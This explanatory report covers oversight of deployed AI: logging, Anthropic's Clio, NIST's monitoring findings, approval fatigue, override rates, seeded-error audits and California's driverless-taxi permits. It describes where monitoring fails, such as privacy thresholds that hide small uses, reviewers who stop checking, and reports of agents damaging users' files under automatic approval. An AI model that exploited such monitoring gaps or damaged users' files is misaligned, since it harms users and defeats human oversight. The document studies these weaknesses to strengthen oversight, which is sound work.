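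Metadata is often enough to check a deployment's users, data and permissions. Tasks and stakes are harder to judge without the content, because a neutral summary and one that in effect recommends a decision leave the same metadata. VA's inspectors, by contrast, could read the prompts that staff had shared but had no metadata to show how common clinical use was.

Collecting only metadata is less intrusive but still poses a privacy risk. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, relays a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help an outsider identify its user.

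### What providers, deployers and outsiders can see

A provider can see requests from thousands of customers, but often only in fragments. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls, which are requests by a model to use other software. The calls came through the company's public API, which connects customers' own programs to its Claude models. Anthropic had no reliable way to join separate requests into sessions, so the researchers had to analyse each call on its own. They could not tell whether a financial trade that Claude ordered had gone through, or whether a person had later reviewed an agent's work. They could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, where they studied how much independence users give it.

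A provider also doesn't know what each customer has approved. The council's provider would see the fraud team's request as just another request for a summary. Provider data can show that many organisations are starting to use a model for benefit cases, but not which of them approved that use.

The deployer knows what it approved and can match the log to its staff list and case files, but it sees only what passes through its own systems. Rao and colleagues report that staff with authorised AI tools may still use personal accounts for some queries, and that organisations struggle to know who is using which systems. A log can therefore understate unapproved use. If the council blocks requests about other benefits and officers take them to a chatbot on their phones, the logged share of requests outside the approved tasks will fall, although the unapproved work continues with even less oversight.

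Logs can be incomplete even when the use is official. Participants in NIST's workshops said that logs were scattered across different parts of a system and that they could not see how outside applications handled data.

Outsiders depend on what others publish or disclose. They can read federal agencies' inventories of AI uses, and reporters sometimes obtain records, as Steven Hsieh did with the Kingsland city manager's ChatGPT history. Outsiders can also read public collections of chatbot conversations, but these lean towards casual use. Companies have reasons to share little. Rao and colleagues mention trade secrets, legal exposure, promises to business customers, and personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent.

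### How Clio summarises conversations

Providers hold far more conversations than staff could read, and reading them would invade users' privacy. Anthropic's answer is a system called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe in detail. It works in five steps:

1. A small Claude model goes through a sample of conversations and answers set questions about each one, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details. Ordinary code collects simpler facts, such as the number of messages.
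2. Another model turns each description of a task into a list of 768 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the descriptions into clusters whose numbers lie close together.
4. A larger Claude model receives 50 descriptions from each cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a short title and summary that set the cluster apart.
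5. Claude arranges the clusters under broader headings. Analysts browse the headings and clusters without seeing the conversations.

The team estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. To test accuracy, they generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio placed 94 per cent under the right topic, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, it scored 84 per cent. The team also checked 200 summaries of real conversations by hand and found 96 per cent accurate.

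These results are good, but they don't show how well Clio detects new uses. For the 94 per cent test, the team supplied the 20 correct headings, and Clio only had to sort its clusters under them. Each topic had almost 1,000 conversations on average, while a new use might have a dozen. The team also let Clio make up its own headings and found them sensible, but judged this by inspection and gave no accuracy score.

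The summaries were least reliable for long conversations on several topics, where they sometimes left out some of the user's requests. These omissions matter because people may drift from an approved task to an unapproved one within one conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) estimates that roughly 10 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer chat service, cover more than one topic. Clio assigns each of these conversations to a single cluster.

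Clusters are also a poor measure of growth, since two runs on the same data produce different ones. If a cluster for benefit decisions grows from 2 to 3 per cent of conversations between June and July, the model may just have drawn the boundaries differently. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to see what each category contains. The council could use its approved and excluded tasks as the fixed categories, add one for "other", and look at clusters within "other" for uses nobody anticipated.

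### What the privacy thresholds hide

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. It instructs the model to omit private details when summarising conversations and again when describing clusters. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, and a model then checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated checker found private information in about 10 per cent of the raw conversations, 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions.

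The minimum cluster size makes growth in scope harder to detect, because new uses start small. If the minimum is 50 accounts and 12 people start using a chatbot to decide benefit claims, their conversations will not appear as a separate cluster until 38 more people join them. The council's entire housing-benefit team has only 40 officers, fewer than the minimum. Anthropic acknowledges the same limit in its study of agents, where tasks performed by only a few customers do not appear.

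A small use can also end up inside a larger cluster, because Anthropic now merges some clusters that are too small on their own. It plans to raise the minimums substantially, after outside testers linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Higher minimums will protect users better, but they will also keep new uses hidden for longer.

Tamkin and colleagues treat information as private if it would identify a 15-person business. Clio's research version therefore cannot show whether one small organisation's deployment has grown, and it isn't meant to. It is better suited to showing changes across a large population of users.

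Anthropic also runs a version of Clio for safety work, without the minimum cluster sizes. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that a small number of authorised staff can link this version's results to individual accounts. For example, the company used it in October 2024 to look for unexpected risks after releasing a model that could operate a computer. It still looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can miss a single serious case.

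### How Anthropic uses the tool now

Anthropic has renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and begun to run studies for outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers received only cluster descriptions and counts, and Anthropic passed clusters that showed misuse to its Safeguards team. The company also uses privacy-preserving analysis for its own research, including a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions.

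The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. The study covers a single period, so readers can't tell from it whether the share was rising. The pilot also left out data from business and API customers, who run many of the deployments where growth in scope matters most.

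Results like these depend heavily on how researchers word their questions. If they ask Claude for a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however minor. According to the appendix, descriptions can "assume the worst", turning ordinary legal guidance into "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind a cluster.

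Privacy protection is also disputed. Testers at Imperial College London spent two weeks on the pilot's results and could not identify any users. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that layered protections of this kind can still leak private details, and argues that the audit assumed too weak an adversary.

### What NIST found about monitoring

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues sorted the results into six categories of monitoring. No category is directly about whether use has widened, though monitoring in some of them might detect the fraud team's use of the council's assistant.

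| Category | What it asks | Would it catch the fraud team's use? |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Only if the intention covers who uses it |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | No |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and high-quality for people? | Perhaps, if the monitor looks at who the users are |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Only if the council treats this use as misuse |
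| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules and directives? | Yes, if the council's scope statement counts as one |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Unlikely |

The assistant could pass most of these checks while its scope grew, because it would be reliable, secure and always available, and its summaries might be excellent. But one workshop participant pointed out that knowing who uses a system "changes the stakes", and the report lists poor knowledge of users as a gap.

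The barriers the report describes include partial visibility, privacy and a lack of agreed metrics. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, and that teams calculated their metrics differently for different uses. Two councils could therefore both report that 5 per cent of requests fell outside the approved tasks and mean different things by it.

Suppliers also change their products quickly. Before new features went live, participants found it hard to make sure that the features complied with policy and could be monitored. For example, VA's Copilot Chat gained web search after the inspectors' review, and a log designed for the old version might have no field for the websites that the new one consults. The report collects opinions from participants and papers, so it identifies difficulties that practitioners recognise but doesn't measure how common each one is.

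### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. One purpose is to identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification, so the Act gives logs a role in detecting some kinds of growth. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Authorities can ask providers for access if they give reasons.

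These duties have been postponed to December 2027 or later, but Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the postponement left the core high-risk obligations in place.

For most systems, the Act doesn't specify which fields a log must contain, but it does for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. They don't have to include the reason for the search. A council could probably comply without recording its users' teams or tasks, but it would then be unable to calculate most of the indicators it needs.

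The duties apply only to high-risk systems, so they don't initially cover a deployment that later drifts into high-risk use. By the time the council discovers that its assistant has been recommending payment decisions, it may have no record of how this began. The council would do better to start logging when it approves the assistant.

Drift can also take longer than six months to show. The council approved its assistant for twelve months from March 2026. If the council deletes each log entry after six months, reviewers in March 2027 can compare current use with the previous September, but not with the first months of the deployment. The council can avoid this by deleting the content of conversations early but keeping monthly totals by team, task and data source for as long as the deployment lasts.

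### Using the logs to watch staff

A log that a council keeps to monitor its assistant also records a lot about its employees. The July entry shows that Officer 31 accepted a summary after six seconds. The monitoring would itself become a case of function creep if a manager used thousands of such entries to rank officers by speed, or searched their questions for signs that they don't know the benefit rules.

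A log entry that can identify an officer is personal data, so using it to appraise staff would have to pass the GDPR's compatibility test. That use would probably fail, because officers cannot realistically refuse to use their employer's systems and could lose their jobs as a result.

Anthropic faces a similar objection on a larger scale. Tamkin and colleagues recognise that people could misuse a tool like Clio in ways that interfere with privacy or civil liberties. To guard against this, they restrict access, collect as little data as possible, limit how long the company keeps it, and leave out analysis by location. These measures are sensible, but the safety version of Clio can trace results to accounts, so users' protection depends partly on Anthropic's rules about who may run that version and why.

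The council could replace officers' names with codes and give the key to someone outside their line management. Monitors could start with totals for each team and read the content only when an indicator gives them a specific reason. Team totals can hide a habit that only one officer has, but officers who expect the log to affect their appraisals have a reason to move their questions to personal accounts, where the council cannot see them.

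The council should also record who opens the log and for what reason. If line managers start opening it shortly before annual appraisals, someone needs to ask them why.

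## Does granting an AI system more autonomy show that it has earned trust?

People who use an AI system for months often check its work less, which gives it more autonomy. Whether it has earned that autonomy depends on how many errors it makes and how many of them people still catch, but logs rarely contain either number. Officer 31, for example, accepted a case summary after six seconds. The log entry would look the same whether the assistant's summaries were so reliable that a glance was enough or the officer had stopped reading them.

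Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents has detailed figures on how checking changes among users of one product, the programming tool Claude Code. The company thought the growth of automatic approval in these figures suggested "a steady accumulation of trust", but several other explanations also fit.

### How Claude Code's users change

A Claude Code user describes a job, and Claude reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic calls each stretch of work a turn. At the time of the study, users had to approve each action by default, but they could switch to full auto-approval.

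| Measure | Start of the comparison | End of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% among users with around 10 sessions | About 9% among more experienced users |
| Length of the longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 | Over 45 minutes in January 2026 |
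| Length of the median turn | About 45 seconds | About 45 seconds |
| Human interventions per session, Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 in August 2025 | 3.3 in December 2025 |

Typical use hardly changed. The near-doubling is at the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, so it reflects a small number of ambitious jobs.

Anthropic's case for trust is based largely on the finding that experienced users both auto-approve more and interrupt more. New users approve each action before it happens, so they seldom need to stop Claude halfway. Experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. If they had stopped paying attention, they would probably interrupt less.

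This argument is reasonable, but interruptions are a weak measure of how closely users check Claude's work. When Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, users had interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent, and because they had enough help to continue alone in 7 per cent. Users who let Claude work for longer also have more time to interrupt each turn, so the rate per turn could rise even if they watched no more closely. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

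People also seem to check less where the work is harder. In the study's sample of API tool calls, people were involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent of those on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic says one likely reason is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. In that case, people would check less whether or not they trusted the system. Claude estimated these shares without access to any later review by customers, and it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

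The figures for Anthropic's own staff are better evidence of earned trust, because they include results. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell. Carelessness alone would not explain both changes. But Claude judged whether each task succeeded, so a subtle error that the user missed could easily count as a success. The intervention figure is also an average over all sessions, not only those with the hardest tasks.

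### Users, defaults and tasks

A change in who uses a system can move an average even if nobody changes their habits. Suppose experienced users run 1,000 sessions a month and auto-approve 40 per cent of them, while new users run another 1,000 and auto-approve 20 per cent. The overall share is 30 per cent. If new users then run 3,000 sessions, the share falls to 25 per cent. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, so Anthropic suspects that a similar change in the mix of users helped shorten the longest turns after mid-January.

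Grouping users by experience, as Anthropic did for auto-approval, avoids this problem, but the most experienced group includes only people who kept using Claude heavily. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who were disappointed with Claude had probably left or cut back long before that, and some of the enthusiasts who remained may have been happy to auto-approve from the start. Comparing the same people's early and late sessions would show how much they changed.

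Changes to default settings can also increase autonomy. Anthropic acknowledged in February that part of the rise might be users adjusting a cautious default to their taste. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in "auto mode" since 14 August, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another setting. In auto mode, software checks Claude's actions and blocks those it classes as risky, instead of the user approving each one. Sessions without manual approval would therefore have jumped in August even if nobody's trust had changed. At a small firm on the Team plan whose administrator had never touched the setting, the deployment gained autonomy without anyone at the firm deciding to grant it.

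Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up from June, makes it unlikely that users check less because they give Claude easier work. It covers sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent, while the share spent operating software, such as deploying and configuring it, grew from 14 to 21 per cent. The share spent on writing and data analysis doubled to about 20 per cent. The estimated value of an average session, based on what freelancers charge for similar work, rose by 27 per cent overall, and by about a third even among sessions spent fixing code.

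Price is only a rough guide to difficulty, but nothing here suggests the work was getting simpler. However, the range of tasks was changing while people granted more autonomy, so trust earned by fixing code may not carry over to deploying software.

The same follow-up offers some support for the trust explanation. In sessions where the user seemed to be an expert at the task, each prompt led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with five in novices' sessions. The difference remained when Anthropic compared similar kinds of work, of similar value, by people in similar occupations. Experts also succeeded more often. So people who know the subject, and can presumably judge the results, let Claude do more per prompt. This evidence is weaker because Claude rated both the users' expertise and their success from the same transcripts.

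### Approval fatigue

People who get too many permission requests may stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in its engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August 2026 it put the figure at 97 per cent.

Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. The August post has a more informative comparison, in which users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Users seem to read the plans and approve the permission requests without reading them closely, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

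Some software developers say they approve AI agents' permission requests out of habit. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said they approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver. Others had relaxed because the agent had performed reliably several times, which is closer to trust. The approvals look the same in a log whatever the reason, so Salerno and colleagues advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence that a user wants the same decision made automatically.

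Fatigue can also lead people to switch to automatic approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that automatic approval contributed to the damage in 80 of them. According to the paper, users chose automatic approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval causes harm. But they do show that some users turn off the prompts to escape them, so fatigue could account for part of the rise from 20 to 40 per cent in Anthropic's study.

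In February, Anthropic linked the growth of auto-approval to trust. In August, when it had a replacement for manual approval to promote, it cited the high approval rate as a sign that many users were "clicking through reflexively". Both descriptions could be accurate for different users, or for the same user at different times of day.

### Do people notice errors without a warning?

When a system usually works, the people monitoring it tend to check less and miss its failures. Psychologists call this automation complacency. A related tendency, automation bias, is to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it.

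Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people oversee a coding agent. Thirty-six programmers each used one to complete six Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code failed the supplied checks, so the programmer got a warning. In the last two, its code broke a requirement but still passed the checks. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

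They fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with a recorded result, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the error.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but much of that extra care may have worn off after a single success. People fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This result is tentative because the 11 cases came from only six people, and programmers did no better overall after a visible failure than before one.

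Dissanayake and colleagues also found that programmers with more experience of AI agents were no better at fixing silent errors. Skill in Python did help, with advanced programmers fixing 57 per cent and beginners 17 per cent. These findings bear on Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users interrupt more because they have "more honed instincts" for when to step in. Those instincts may come from knowledge of the subject rather than experience with the tool.

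Even that knowledge gives limited protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

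A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 found a smaller effect with a real chatbot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 84.9 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 points. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. Bad advice can therefore mislead trained people who are free to ignore it. The trial did not test whether the physicians' checking got worse as they used the chatbot more.

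The evidence for automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. The effect was weaker or absent when experts did tasks that resembled their real work. Many of the other studies used online workers who had no stake in the result and every reason to finish quickly, so they may exaggerate how much a housing-benefit officer would miss.

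### What a falling override rate can mean

An override rate is the share of a system's outputs that human reviewers reject or change. If *e* is the share of outputs that contain an error, and *c* is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, then

override rate ≈ *e* × *c*

Suppose the council's assistant drafts 1,000 replies a month. In spring, 10 per cent of the drafts contain an error and officers catch 80 per cent of those errors, which makes the override rate 8 per cent. By autumn the override rate has fallen to 4 per cent.

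| Month | Drafts with an error (*e*) | Errors caught (*c*) | Overrides per 1,000 drafts | Errors sent out per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 10% | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| Autumn, if the assistant improved | 5% | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| Autumn, if officers checked less | 10% | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| Autumn, if both happened | 8% | 50% | 40 | 40 |

The head of benefits would see 40 overrides in autumn whether the number of wrong replies reaching claimants had halved, doubled or tripled. That number could have doubled even though the assistant had improved, if officers relaxed their checking more than the improvement justified.

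That combination is quite likely, since people decide how hard to check partly by how many errors they expect. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) demonstrates the mechanism in a simulation with an AI model as the reviewer. When told the true error rate, 30 per cent, the reviewer looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When told the rate was 3 per cent, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 per cent of cases. People may respond less sharply than the model did.

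The formula is approximate because reviewers also change outputs that contain no error. If officers reworded 3 per cent of the correct drafts in spring as a matter of taste and later stopped, the override rate would fall by 2.7 points even if *e* and *c* stayed the same. The council can reduce this problem by asking officers to mark whether each change corrects an error.

Published data can be ambiguous in the same way. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents on GitHub in the first seven months of 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the average approval rate rose from 30.5 to 36.6 per cent. Four measures of how informative the comments were showed no significant decline, although reviewers who had grown careless might be expected to write vaguer or more repetitive comments. The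 agents may have been writing better code by then, or the reviewers may have been approving worse code. The approval rate fits either explanation without an independent measure of the code's quality. The same is true of the fall in rejected Claude Code prompts from 7 to 3 per cent between Anthropic's two posts, assuming that both counted prompts in the same way.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to build and test software, suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. An operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". To make this comparison, the council needs to measure *e* or *c* separately.

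### Planting errors to test the reviewers

A seeded-error test measures *c*. Someone outside the benefits team plants known errors, such as a wrong appeal deadline, in a few drafts and mixes those drafts into the officers' normal work. The tester counts how many errors the officers catch and withdraws any draft with a missed error before it reaches a claimant.

If officers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, *c* is about 80 per cent. With an override rate of 4 per cent, *e* is then about 5 per cent, so the assistant has improved. If they catch only 20, *c* is about 40 per cent and *e* is still about 10 per cent. Fifty planted errors are enough for the tester to tell these two results apart, because their 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 67 to 89 per cent and from 28 to 54 per cent. With only ten, the intervals for eight catches and four catches would overlap.

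Before changing Claude Code's default, Anthropic commissioned a test of how well people check permission prompts. An outside company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the commands shown early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those shown after 50 or more prompts. A fall in the system's error rate can't explain that decline, because every session included a dangerous command. Weaker checking is the natural explanation, although each tester saw only one such command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, and people might check more carefully when their own files are at risk.

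*Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can overstate how well real errors are detected. This can happen if the planted errors are easier to spot. Its researchers planned to compare planted errors with natural ones but couldn't, because the AI model writing the drafts made no natural errors in 140 briefs. The council could avoid planting obvious errors by basing them on ones that claimants or appeal panels have found in the past.

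Timing also affects the result. If the council ran its test the week after a newspaper reported a wrongly refused claim, officers would probably catch more errors than usual. The council would learn more by planting a few errors each month, at unpredictable times, than by running one large annual test that officers expect.

### Auditing the finished work

An independent audit can measure the errors that reviewers missed. Auditors check a random sample of replies that officers have already reviewed, without knowing which ones the officers changed. In a sample of 200 autumn replies, they would expect about two remaining errors if the assistant had improved and about 12 if officers were checking less. The council can also estimate *e* by adding the errors that officers caught to those they missed. If officers caught 40 errors per 1,000 replies and missed ten, the estimate is 5 per cent. If they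 caught 40 and missed 60, it is 10 per cent.

The sample has to include drafts that officers accepted unchanged. Many quality checks concentrate on disputed cases, but an officer who has stopped reading the drafts won't dispute any of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements for this reason. It also suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. The same precaution would help the auditors, because a fluent draft could sway them as it did the officers. For benefit letters, they could work out the correct deadline or amount from the case file before reading the letter.

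An audit that finds no errors in 50 replies can reassure people too soon, because the true error rate could still be almost 6 per cent. Auditors need about 300 error-free replies to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, and about 30,000 to rule out a serious error that occurs once in 10,000 replies. Sampling is therefore a poor safeguard against rare disasters, and the council would do better to guard against them by limiting what the assistant can do.

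The council's scope statement requires an officer to read every reply before sending it. If officers have stopped doing so without anyone agreeing to the change, the assistant has gained autonomy through drift, even if its test results are excellent. The head of benefits could use those results to relax the rule for simple replies, such as confirmations that a form has arrived, and keep it for letters about money.

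## What does a deliberate, evidence-based expansion look like?

After a good audit, the head of benefits could relax the rule that officers read every reply and put that decision in writing. The council would then have a record of who widened the assistant's scope and why. California has years of such records for driverless taxis, because companies there need permission for each expansion.

### Permits for driverless taxis

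California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judges whether driverless cars are safe enough for public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in them and charge fares.

In California, a company first tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to run a commercial service. In April, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced revised rules that require at least 50,000 test miles for cars in each testing phase. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicles, software and operations are safe. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) similarly moves companies from free pilot rides to paid service. In February 2022, it let Waymo and Cruise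 start charging for rides with a safety driver on board (CPUC, 2022).

Each company's permission covers an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which its cars are designed to drive themselves. Waymo received California's first permit to test cars without a safety driver in October 2018. Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018) reports that the cars could drive by day and night, in fog, and on roads with speed limits up to 65 miles per hour. The permit covered only parts of five neighbouring towns, and Automotive Fleet quotes Waymo's plan to expand the area "as we gain confidence and experience".

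The domain is a baseline that is partly built into the cars, because the company must certify that they are designed to be incapable of driving autonomously outside it. Under California DMV's current rules, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must apply for a new approval before its cars drive in new areas, on new types of road, at new times, in conditions the permit excluded, or at more than 15 miles per hour above the approved maximum. It must also apply before it adds a new model of vehicle or a different level of automation. For each of these changes, it must update its safety case and drive at least 25,000 test miles across the intended domain.

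A company that doubles its fleet within the approved area increases its volume but not its scope, and it doesn't need a new approval under the list. The list also leaves out software updates, although a new version can change how every car behaves on streets the DMV approved years ago.

CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates of each expansion of Waymo's paid driverless service.

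| What the approval added | DMV approval | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
| Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle, the Ojai | 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 |

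Anyone can use these dates to work out where Waymo was allowed to carry paying passengers on a given day. The approvals also come before the service begins. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the company will expand gradually, starting with San Diego. If its taxis appear in Sacramento next year, the decision allowing them will already be on file.

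A deliberate expansion gives people a chance to object before it reaches them, which they rarely get when scope creeps. San Diego's transit system and its taxi committee protested against the latest expansion before the service arrived, citing lost jobs, the lack of local control and the risk of stalled cars blocking buses and trolleys. CPUC staff rejected both protests because they raised matters of general policy or road safety, which that review did not cover.

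### Withdrawing permission

CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* records that Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, received the agency's first approval for paid driverless service in June 2022. The CPUC widened that approval on 10 August 2023, the same day it approved Waymo's service. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service. It judged the cars unsafe to operate in public and said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV also said that Cruise had not at first shown it video of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this.

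The CPUC's authorisation depends on the DMV's, so the suspension also ended Cruise's paid service. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, which put it back at the first stage. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* still lists a Cruise permit as suspended.

A regulator can withdraw permission only if it learns what went wrong, and in this case the DMV relied heavily on the company for the video. The current rules require regular reports of miles driven, collisions and immobilised cars. They also let police officers file a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, which gives the DMV a source of information other than the company.

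The rules allow the DMV to withdraw part of a permission, for example by excluding a type of road or requiring a safety driver. In November 2026, it excluded freeways from Waymo's permission. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after several cars drove into construction zones, and its June recall report described more than a dozen such incidents. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return of freeway rides on 29 July. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

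The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrective action is effective. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states, but kept running on ordinary streets. The DMV has given no date for lifting the ban.

Waymo took corrective action after the May incidents, but its cars drove into a work zone again about three months after freeway rides resumed. A company therefore needs evidence that a fix works before it restores service, much as it needed evidence for the original expansion.

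### How much does a clean record prove?

Waymo has a strong safety record on ordinary streets. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Potter reports that by November 2026 Waymo was claiming 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury.

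The 2025 comparison excluded freeways, so it could not show that Waymo was ready for them. The problem on Route 101 would also not have appeared in crash figures, because the cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt.

Even a perfect record only limits how often failures are likely to happen. Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent. The probability of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, set this probability to 5 per cent:

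(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Auditors therefore need about 300 error-free replies to support "below 1 per cent" and about 30,000 to support "below 1 in 10,000". A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a system that fails once in 300 replies needs about 170 more error-free replies to support "below 1 per cent" again.

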